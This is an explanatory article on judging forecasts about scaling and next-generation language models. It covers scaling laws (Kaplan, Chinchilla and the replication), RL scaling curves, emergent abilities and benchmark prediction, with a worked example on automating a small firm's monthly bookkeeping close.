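# How to assess forecasts of what scaling will deliver for next-generation language models

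## What a forecast about the next model claims

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. So do agents, which are programs that let a model use software tools and work through a task in many steps. A few companies build the strongest models and release new ones every few months, but the people who buy, regulate or invest in them have to plan years ahead, so forecasts about future models are common. Some forecasts are about the model itself, such as its score on a mathematics test, and others are about its effects, such as how many accountants a firm will need. Most rely on the observation that scaling, which means training larger models with more data and computing power, has so far produced better models.

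### How developers make a model

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns the text it receives into the text it produces. An algorithm, not a programmer, adjusts these numbers during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of training.

Developers start with pretraining. They gather an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and have the model predict each next piece of text. When it predicts badly, the training algorithm adjusts its weights slightly. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Two measurements from this stage appear constantly in forecasts. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations);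 the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. Pretraining loss is the model's average error in predicting text that developers held back from training, so lower is better.

A model fresh from pretraining can continue a document but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on worked examples. They also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks and the algorithm shifts it towards the attempts that scored well. The scores can come from people who compare answers or, in mathematics and programming, from automatic checks such as confirming a sum or running the code. Plenty of paid work can't be checked automatically, and Bengio and colleagues found experts divided over how far the gains from this kind of training extend beyond mathematics and code.

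Inference is the running of a finished model each time somebody uses it. Developers and customers can also spend more at this stage, by letting the model write out long reasoning before it answers. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a riddle about coffee beans, which a model gets wrong when it answers immediately ("sugar cube") but gets right when it first reasons through other options, including a pencil and a candle. Customers usually use a model as part of a system, in which extra software, called scaffolding, gives it memory, a web browser or a set of accounts to work in. Two products built around the same model can therefore perform quite differently.

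Developers can scale in at least three ways: pretraining a larger model on more text, running RL on more tasks, or spending more inference compute on each answer. "Scaling will deliver X" doesn't specify which of these the forecaster means. Since the start of 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, improvements have come increasingly from the stages after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 but still beat it on a range of benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule), so ranking the two by training compute would probably have put them in the wrong order.

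Epoch AI reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its capability index, a single scale built from many benchmarks, rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Developers turned to reasoning models and more RL at roughly the same time, which suggests a link but doesn't establish one. Developers seldom help outsiders separate the causes. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to combined work on pretraining, RL and alignment (getting a model to behave as intended).

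A developer pays for pretraining once, but someone has to pay for inference on every task. A forecast about what a model *can* do may therefore be right, while a forecast about what firms will use it for is wrong because inference is too expensive.

### From inputs to results

Most forecasts follow the same chain, usually without spelling it out:

more inputs → lower loss → higher benchmark scores → reliable and accurate work → economic or military results

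The argument that next year's models will transform accountancy because developers are building bigger data centres depends on all four arrows, and each arrow needs its own evidence.

The step from inputs to loss is the easiest to study, because researchers can train a series of models under controlled conditions and fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results. The step from loss to benchmark scores is harder. Loss is an average over every kind of text, so researchers can't tell from a lower loss which new tasks the model has learned to do. Bengio and colleagues cite the example of adding large numbers, where models improved sharply once people prompted them to work step by step, rather than gradually with size. Scores can also rise with no change in pretraining loss if the developer adds RL or inference compute.

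Benchmark scores and other pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Bengio and colleagues call this the evaluation gap. In one study they cite, an agent wrote working code, but people still had to put significant effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

The last arrow depends on people and institutions as much as on the model. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, separates three events that forecasters often treat as one: a capability first exists somewhere, people build it into products and workflows, and its effects appear in productivity, labour markets or national security. A forecast of human-level AI by 2030 and a forecast of no major effect on jobs until 2045 can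 therefore both be right. Past delays between these events have varied widely. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

The probability that a forecast is right falls faster along such a chain than people expect. If a forecaster is 80% sure that the inputs will arrive, and 80% sure of each of the four later steps given that the earlier ones have happened, the whole forecast has a probability of 0.8^5, or about 33%. A forecaster can shorten the chain, for instance by extending a trend in benchmark scores and ignoring loss, but then has to argue that whatever drove the trend will continue.

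### How forecasters arrive at a date

Sarma and colleagues sort the methods into four families and add one indirect signal. Their subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they take to mean, roughly, systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, but the same methods serve for claims about the next model. (Language models wrote most of the review's prose, under human direction and with human checks on the citations. It is more useful as a map of the field than as a source of new findings.)

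Expert surveys collect dates or probabilities from researchers with direct knowledge of the technology, but the answers are very sensitive to wording. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Crowd forecasts and prediction markets pool many people's guesses and reward the accurate ones. These forecasts respond to news within days, but the organisers have to write questions that somebody can settle, which are often narrower than the ones people care about.

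Compute-centric models project how much computation developers will be able to afford and compare it with an anchor, such as an estimate of the computation in a human brain. Those estimates differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes in such assumptions can move the predicted date by decades. Trend extrapolation takes measurements of released models, such as benchmark scores, and extends the line. It stays closest to observed data but cannot predict a break in the trend. Investment is an indirect signal, because companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres presumably expect a return. But the firms with the boldest forecasts are often the ones spending the money, so their investment does not independently confirm those forecasts. They may also be spending out of fear of a rival.

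Surveys and markets can forecast the final outcome without spelling out the steps that lead to it, while compute models and trend extrapolations make some steps explicit and assume the rest. Agreement among these methods strengthens a forecast only to the extent that they do not all rely on the same few data series.

### Making a claim checkable

A forecast is of little use if nobody can check it afterwards. It must state a quantity, a threshold, a date and a probability, along with the conditions under which the result counts. Three of these conditions matter most. The first is how much can be spent running the model, because many models do better with a larger budget. The second is supervision, because a model whose work an expert corrects is doing a different job from one that works alone. The third is whether the forecast covers only models on public sale or also those that a developer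 keeps for internal use, which may be months ahead.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, goes further into what the numbers behind a dated forecast need. Costa set out to forecast AI milestones from public data, found that the data would not bear it, and published an audit of the data instead. The starting point is a piece of bookkeeping about scores, here in simplified form:

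Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

Y is the score and θ the model's underlying ability. The function h stands for a particular version of a particular benchmark, p for the prompting or agent set-up, r for the inference budget, j for the judge or scoring procedure, and ε for chance. A score can go up because θ went up. It can also go up because someone changed any of the other terms, and a line through published scores does not distinguish the two. Costa would therefore have every dated forecast report at least six things:

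1. what exactly the forecaster is predicting, and for which population;
2. the benchmark, its version, the history of its questions, and the formula that links one version's scores to the next;
3. the exact model, scaffolding, tools, judge and inference budget;
4. the systems for which both the predictor and the outcome are on record, and how the forecaster treats those with gaps;
5. where the data come from, how far the sources depend on one another, and who has repeated the measurements;
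6. a backtest (a check of the method on past data), with its rules fixed in advance.

Public records show why the fourth item matters. Costa compiled them for 62 systems up to August 12, 2026. A forecaster might want to use training compute to predict a model's time horizon, which the evaluation group METR measures as the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. Only seven of the 62 systems have both a compute estimate and a METR horizon. Nineteen of the 27 closed models lack a compute estimate, including every closed model from 2026 in the sample, and none of the 35 open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) has a METR horizon.

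Changing the version of a task set can also distort a forecast. When Costa compared seven systems on METR's old and new task sets, a doubling on the old scale corresponded to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. A forecaster who joins the two series will therefore see some acceleration that comes only from the change of task set. METR's programme alone produced 52 of the 71 substantive measurements in the record.

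Costa picked the sample and does not claim that it covers the whole field, so the percentages describe only that sample. Developers also have private data, which may be much denser. Neither point helps an outsider who has to forecast from the public record.

### An illustration: the monthly close

Here is an invented example: "By the end of 2027 a new model will do a small firm's monthly bookkeeping close without supervision."

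At the end of each month, a bookkeeper matches the ledger against bank statements and other records, posts missing bills and invoices, records accruals (costs the firm has incurred but not yet paid), and explains why the figures differ from the budget. The meaning of a forecast that the next model will do this work depends heavily on who sets the test, even though the work is ordinary and the claim sounds definite.

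*The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026), by the accounting software vendor DualEntry, has 101 short tasks, twelve of them under the heading "month-end close". In a typical one, the model gets the amount customers owe, the percentage the firm expects to lose and the current allowance for bad debts, and must give the correcting entry. The best model passes eleven of the twelve (91.7%).

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 160 accounting tasks built for Mercor, a company that sells data and tests for AI. Each task is set in one of ten fictional companies, and the model has to find the relevant files, about seven on average, among spreadsheets, PDFs and accounting software. The best model in the July 2026 results met 56.4% of the grading criteria. On *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, Mercor's later leaderboard for the same benchmark,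 the top score is 71.5%. We can't tell from this 15-point difference how much the models improved, because the later version has 100 tasks instead of 160 and averages four runs instead of three.

A forecaster who wanted to be held to the claim might rewrite it like this, with thresholds that are again only examples:

| Element | As first stated | A checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | "do the close" | Share of closes in which an outside accountant finds no error above 1% of the month's revenue |
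| Threshold | None | At least 95 of 100 closes, at firms with under 20 staff |
| Date | End of 2027 | Closes for September to November 2027 |
| Price | None | Under $300 per firm per month |
| Supervision | "Without supervision" | Nobody reviews or corrects entries; the owner may answer the model's questions |
| Access | "A new model" | First released in 2027 and on public sale |
| Probability | None | A number, published now |

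If this version comes true, at least one developer will have finished a stronger model and put it on sale by about September 2027. That developer will have spent more on pretraining, RL or inference, or found methods that get more from the same spending.

If the gain came through pretraining, loss must have fallen on text like that in ledgers and contracts, not just on average. A gain through RL doesn't depend on lower loss, but it does require that practice on tasks with automatic checks carried over to questions such as whether a lawyer's fee counts as an expense or as an advance to the client.

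Benchmark scores have also risen on long tasks, measured on one fixed version of the benchmark. In the July results, 58% of the tasks had not been solved by any model on any run, so models must since have solved a good part of them.

A model that can solve a task once may not solve it reliably. Benchek and colleagues ran each model eight times on every task. The most any model solved at least once was 21.5% of tasks, and no model solved more than 2.6% all eight times. An unsupervised bookkeeper has to get every part of the close right every time. Each of the study's fictional companies has sixteen tasks. If a model got each task right 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all sixteen right 44% of the time. To get all sixteen right 95% of the time, it would need to get each one right about 99.7% of the time.

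It would also have to know when to ask the owner a question. The benchmark doesn't test this skill, because its designers excluded tasks that need a person's involvement. One model in their tests read a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 of restricted funds. The forecast also covers every month of the work, so a strong start is not enough. In an earlier test by the start-up Penrose, which Public Accountant describes in *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)*, models worked through a year of a real software company's books, and the strongest were typically within 1% of human accountants after the first month.

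Finally, the model has to do the work at a price small firms will pay. With a cap of $1 per task, Claude Fable 5 met 11.8% of the criteria in *APEX-Accounting*. With a cap of $50, it met 55.2% and spent about $32 a run, or roughly $520 for sixteen tasks. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 came within four points of that score for about $5 a run, so which models qualify could depend on the price condition. Small firms also have to be willing to give a model access to their accounts, and someone has to bear the loss when it posts a wrong entry that no one checked.

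## Controlled training runs and the prediction of loss

Training a frontier model a hundred times with different settings is too expensive, so researchers forecast its loss from smaller models. They fit a scaling law to hundreds of small models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of text, and extrapolate to the larger run before it takes place.

### How researchers make a scaling law

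*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) divides the work into four stages. Researchers first choose a recipe, which covers the model's design, the mixture of text and the training settings, with rules for how these change as the model grows. Next, they train models at several scales. They then measure each finished model's loss. Finally, they choose a formula and search by computer for the constants that bring its curve closest to the measured losses.

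The most widely used formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models at DeepMind:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the pretraining loss.
- N is the number of parameters, another name for the model's weights.
- D is the number of tokens in the training text. A token is a word or a piece of one.
- E is the irreducible loss. Even a perfect predictor would have this much, because nobody can always know which word comes next.
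- A and α describe the penalty for having a limited number of parameters: A sets its size, and α sets how fast it shrinks as N grows.
- B and β do the same for the penalty for limited training text.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total compute is C ≈ 6ND. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer who trains a larger model has to train it on less text.

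Hoffmann and colleagues published the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. They also trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The table applies the formula to Chinchilla and then to two larger runs that split the extra compute evenly between model size (N) and training tokens (D). For ten times the compute, N and D each grow by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

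| | Chinchilla | 10 × compute | 100 × compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 221 billion | 700 billion |
| Tokens | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.690 | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.083 | 0.056 | 0.038 |
| Penalty for limited text | 0.163 | 0.118 | 0.086 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.86 | 1.81 |
| Irreducible share | 87% | 91% | 93% |

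Most of the loss is irreducible, so the same improvement can sound trivial or impressive. Ten times the compute lowers the total loss by less than 4% but removes 29% of the reducible part. Loss is on a logarithmic scale, and e^(−L) gives the probability that the model typically assigns to the actual next token. That probability rises from about 14.4% to 15.5%. The formula doesn't predict how much this increase would improve the model's practical abilities.

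### The dispute over size and data

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had already shown that loss falls smoothly with scale. In their fits, doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, as long as text and compute were plentiful. Their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters. They also concluded that as compute (C) grows, the best model size rises as C^0.73 and the amount of text only as C^0.27. By that rule, a developer with ten times the compute should build a model about 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as much text.

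Developers accordingly built large models such as OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, and trained both on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues then found exponents close to 0.5 for both parameters and training tokens, which meant that these models were much too large for the amount of text they were trained on. They tested this with Chinchilla, which used the same compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text, and outperformed Gopher on nearly every task they tried.

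The mistake had wasted a lot of compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper, estimates that the newer balance reaches the same loss with 1.75 times less compute for models on the scale of GPT-2, and four times less for models on the scale of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM.

Both teams had clean curves, so why did they disagree? Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run, and Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every model. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs. They reproduced Kaplan's original fit, which had an exponent of 0.88 before an adjustment brought it to 0.73, and then changed the set-up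 step by step. These are their results on one of two datasets:

| Set-up | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| As in Kaplan and colleagues | 0.84 |
| Also count the computation in the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises | 0.60 |
| Also match the fall in learning rate to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune the learning rate and other training settings for each model size, with no fall in learning rate | 0.50 |

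The suspected cause accounted for only 0.03 of the gap in exponents, and the last set-up matched Chinchilla's exponent without correcting it. The real causes mostly affected small models. Leaving out the last layer, for example, understated the compute of the larger models by about 10% and of the smallest by about 90%. Kaplan's warm-up was so long that some small models would ideally have finished training before it ended. Errors concentrated at one end of a line change its slope, and the resulting forecast error grows as the line is extended.

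### What the replication found

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best balance in three ways. The first two gave exponents for model size of 0.50 and 0.49, and the third, which used the formula above, gave 0.46. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) checked the third estimate in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the original data, so they recovered data for 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart.

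The published formula fitted these points badly, partly because of rounding. The paper gave β as 0.28, whereas comments in its source files gave 0.2849. At Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the difference inflates the penalty for limited text by about 15%. The fitting program also averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, so it stopped before finding the best constants. Hoffmann's team confirmed this fault. It also explains why they had reported an uncertainty range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent, a precision that would have taken about 600,000 training runs. The faulty constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla was trained on 20.

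When Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula, it agreed with the other two methods and with Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. The replication changed the formula's fitted values but strengthened the case for the practical advice. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in various ways and also found the advice robust.

The constants do matter for forecasting loss. The refitted ones (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43, β = 0.3658) give Chinchilla a loss of 1.97, compared with 1.94 from the published ones. With ten times the compute, the predicted losses are 1.92 and 1.86. At a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, the published formula predicts 1.81, which the refitted formula can't reach with any amount of compute because its irreducible loss is 1.82. That estimate has a standard error of 0.03, so the data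 don't settle which formula has the right irreducible loss.

### The GPT-4 forecast

The best-known success of the method is a forecast in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI's engineers used a simpler curve, L = aC^b + c, in which C is training compute, c is the irreducible loss, and a and b are fitted constants. They fitted it to models trained in the same way as GPT-4 but with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. They measured loss on the company's own code, which they had kept out of the training data. They made the forecast shortly after the large run began and used none of its partial results. GPT-4's final loss fell almost exactly on the curve.

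This is stronger evidence than a curve fitted to finished models, because the engineers' prediction could have turned out wrong. But it is a single case that the developer chose to publish, and a company that had missed its forecast would have had less reason to publish. Outsiders also cannot repeat the exercise, because OpenAI gave compute only relative to GPT-4 and withheld the model's size, data and training method.

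### How far the curve reaches

A factor of 10,000 can't be assumed to be the normal range. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that their results showed some curvature, so lines fitted to the smallest models gave different predictions from lines fitted to the largest. They also had only two comparable runs at large scale, Gopher and Chinchilla.

Even if the formula is right, other sets of constants may match the data as well as the one the usual fitting program returns. Mlodozeniec and Frei searched for such alternatives using four sets of training runs from earlier papers. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, the resulting curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset, in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Part of this spread arose because the standard program had often stopped short of the best fit. Better searching may not eliminate the spread, since on artificial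 data two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75.

The loss curve is nearly flat at large amounts of compute, so a small error in predicted loss corresponds to a large error in compute. With the published Chinchilla constants, an error of 0.02 in loss corresponds to a 1.8-fold error in compute at Chinchilla's scale, and to more than a threefold error at a hundred times that scale. A scaling law may therefore forecast the loss of a planned run quite well and still predict poorly how much compute a target loss will take.

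*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one of 268 million. The small models were very sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) that researchers choose before training. Trying 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size was too few to fit a usable law, while 64 gave an imprecise law and 256 an accurate one. Larger models were less sensitive, and the share of random combinations that came close to the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million.

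So small experiments can reveal a real scaling law, and in this case the law held for a model about eight times larger than any in the fit. Beyond that it became unreliable. Laws that the team fitted to separate samples of runs agreed near the data but diverged at larger sizes, because each sample gave a different estimate of the irreducible loss. That estimate can affect which of two designs looks better. When the team compared two positions for the normalisation layer, a standard component, the fitted laws predicted that the second would overtake the first beyond the tested sizes if each design had its own irreducible loss, but that the first would stay ahead if both shared one.

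The largest of OpenAI's small runs were probably far bigger than any of these, which may be one reason why its forecast reached further.

### Scaling reinforcement learning

None of these laws covers RL, where developers have been increasing their spending quickly. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, cite a more than tenfold rise in RL compute between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. They set out to give RL a scaling law of its own. Their measure is the pass rate, the share of attempts that solve a problem. It can't rise above 100%, so they fitted an S-shaped curve:

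R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after RL compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is now the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, and B now sets how steeply it climbs. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. If B is 2, roughly the value for the team's own recipe, the model has made 80% of the gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid.

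The team trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose answers a program could check, and tested it on 1,000 problems from the same collection that were kept out of training. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) of a run and extended it to 100,000, and the later results followed it closely. On a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours stayed accurate up to 45,000.

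That forecast extrapolates by a factor of two to three, from the beginning of a run to the rest of it. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 predicted a large run from separate small ones, which is harder and more useful to someone deciding whether to start. The ceiling for RL also varies with the training recipe. In one comparison, changing the numerical precision of the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that looked better early on had lower ceilings. Three repeats of the same recipe gave ceilings that varied by about ±0.02, so smaller differences between recipes may be noise.

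A wider range seems possible in simpler settings. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* reports forecasts from 2026 that held for up to a hundred times more compute, but these were for two game environments and involved no language model.

The curve also applies only to problems like those in training. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. They also found that how well fitted curves predicted later performance depended on the training mixture and the subject. A good RL curve in mathematics is therefore weak evidence for a forecast about bookkeeping.

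### What a scaling law licenses

A pretraining law can predict the approximate loss of a model trained with the same recipe and text source as the runs in the fit, but with a given amount more compute than the largest of them. If the recipe changes, the law's constants may change too. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of publicly available models and found that no single curve described them all, because performance improved with size and data at different rates in families with different designs and training methods.

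E measures how unpredictable a particular text is, so its value depends on the source of the text. Losses also depend on how a developer divides text into tokens, so if one company reports a loss of 1.9 and another reports 1.8, we can't tell from those figures which has the better model. The supply of text also limits where the law applies. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to runs that used less than one full pass through the data. By their first method, a model with a trillion parameters needs about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP and 21 trillion tokens. A developer who has to repeat text to reach that many tokens is training under conditions that the fitted runs didn't cover.

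There is no fixed limit on how far a forecast can extrapolate, but the evidence above suggests that a well-tuned set of small runs can support one for a model several times larger. A forecast for a model hundreds of times beyond the largest run needs either an earlier successful forecast with the same recipe, as OpenAI later had, or a range of predicted losses wide enough to cover the rival fits. Developers can check these conditions for their own models, but outsiders usually can't, because the recipe, the data and often the compute are secret. So when outsiders say that "the scaling laws" predict something about the next frontier model, they are normally using constants fitted to a different model.

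## From loss to benchmark scores

A developer that correctly forecasts its next model's loss still doesn't know how the model will score on a benchmark. Loss is an average over many tokens, most of which have nothing to do with the benchmark. The score depends on a few tokens in each answer and on the rule for marking them.

A model's loss on the right answer to a multiple-choice question doesn't determine whether it gets the question right. The testing program usually compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed answers and marks the question correct if the right answer has the highest. A model that gives the right answer 20% fails if it gives a wrong option 25%, but passes if it gives every wrong option 10% and the rest to words that aren't on the list.

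Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. Each step in the calculation that turns the right answer's probability into a final score weakened the relationship with scale. The score depends on how that probability compares with the probabilities of the wrong answers offered, so a forecaster has to predict those too. According to the study, scaling laws for wrong answers might be achievable, but a law for pretraining loss doesn't provide them.

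### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 many researchers thought that some scores were unpredictable in principle. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The score stays near chance as training compute grows, then climbs steeply. GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23 FLOP on the same test, so the threshold depends on the model family as well as the task.

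GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even at its largest size. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was to blame and suggested a different kind of model. Google's PaLM, trained with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, later beat chance without such a redesign. A forecaster who extended GPT-3's flat scores, or accepted its developers' diagnosis, would have wrongly predicted that a larger model of the same kind would also fail.

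A year later Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a simpler explanation: the jumps come mostly from the scoring rule. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability p^L. For a ten-token answer:

| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right | Wrong tokens per answer, on average |
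|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

The middle column alone suggests that models suddenly gain the ability to do the task, but the right-hand column shows steady improvement. Small tests exaggerate this apparent jump, because a model that answers one question in a thousand correctly will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions.

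Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge that errors in real answers are not independent, so they checked the idea on real models. They scored GPT-3 models' answers to multiplication and addition problems in two ways. Exact matching produced a jump, while counting the wrong tokens produced a smooth curve. With a larger test, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, they found that more than 92% of the abilities others had labelled emergent appeared under one of two scoring rules, exact matching or multiple choice. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the probability a model gives an answer and the outcome.

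The strongest part of this evidence comes from re-marking identical answers, because nothing about the models changed. The results don't support the much larger conclusion that Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, drew in an article under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable".

Users often need the whole answer to be right, as with a ledger entry, where one wrong digit makes the entry wrong. A jump in exact accuracy is therefore a real change in what the model is good for, even if per-token accuracy improved gradually. The jump is also hard to forecast from the smooth curve. If per-token accuracy is forecast to be 0.95 but turns out to be 0.94 or 0.96, a ten-token answer comes out right 54% or 66% of the time instead of 60%. A 100-token answer comes out right 13% of the time at a per-token accuracy of 0.98 and 37% of the time at 0.99.

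Wei and colleagues had raised the scoring explanation themselves. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that models' loss on the correct answers was falling while their scores were still near chance. But the falling loss didn't show when the scores would start to rise. It is easier to find a smooth measure after scores have risen than to know in advance which measure to track and what value marks the start of useful ability.

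Some jumps may also be real. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on the theory of deep learning, distinguishes jumps that a scoring rule creates from those that occur when a new mechanism forms inside the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into models' inner workings, concludes that individual abilities can still change sharply with scale, and that laws fitted to small models offer limited insight into larger ones. Scoring rules probably explain the jumps in many of the famous charts, but forecasters can't assume that they will explain future jumps.

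### Predicting a score in two stages or directly

The commonest way to forecast a score has two stages. Researchers first fit a scaling law that predicts loss from compute. They often use the loss on the benchmark's correct answers, which is closer to the test than loss on general text. Then they take models that they have already trained and fit a curve from loss to accuracy, typically an S-shaped one:

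accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

L is the loss, b is the score at chance, and a is the maximum rise above chance. L₀ is the loss at which the score has made half of that rise. k sets how steep the curve is, and is negative because accuracy rises as loss falls. To forecast a future model's score, the researchers put its predicted loss into this curve. Meta used a version of this method for its Llama 3 models.

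Any error in the loss forecast carries over into the predicted score. If accuracy rises by 50 points while loss falls by 0.2, an error of 0.02 in the loss shifts the prediction by about 5 points, and by more in the steep middle of the curve.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, left out the loss altogether and predicted accuracy from compute:

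−ln Q = A / C^α

C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. Q is accuracy, rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. A model that answers 62.5% of questions correctly on a test with four options per question has Q = 0.5. If α were 0.3, a value chosen for illustration, ten times the compute would raise the percentage of correct answers to 78%, and a hundred times would raise it to 88%.

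The Apple team trained models with up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments. They fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. Across twelve benchmarks, the errors averaged 2.0 percentage points and ranged from 0.5 on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). In a separate comparison, the direct law's error averaged 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-stage method. On one benchmark, a two-stage curve fitted the smaller models better than one of the direct formulas did, but predicted the larger models worse. A close fit to past models is therefore weak evidence that a forecast will be accurate.

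The direct method's law can't be fitted to an ability that has barely begun to show, which is where emergence would matter most. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored within five points of chance because those scores were too noisy. The method also depends on the training text. When they trained models only on C4, a collection of web pages, scores on mathematics and code stayed at chance. They also tested models straight after pretraining rather than finished products.

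The same paper describes a longer extrapolation, in which OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, which changes more smoothly than the pass rate itself. Results on individual problems sometimes got worse with scale even though the average improved.

### How many tasks scale predictably

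Krajewski and colleagues worked with popular benchmarks, but results for a wider range of tasks are much less encouraging. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that a simple formula linked loss to score for only 18 (39%). On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped about, showed no trend, or stayed flat before a sudden rise.

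The results also depended on details of the set-up. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, one training text looked better than another when the researchers measured loss on web pages, but worse when they measured it on computer code. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell with scale in one research group's data but followed a clean curve in another's, although both groups trained models on some of the same texts. The groups used different model designs and numbers of answer options.

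This only partly contradicts the Apple result, because a task can look unpredictable when the models are too small for it. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) checks eleven benchmarks on small models. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, accuracy at 10^20 FLOP was 50.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. On BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions, scores fell as compute rose. COPA has only 100 questions, so the standard error of a single score was 4.8 points. Krajewski and colleagues, using much larger models, predicted WinoGrande scores to within 1.2 points.

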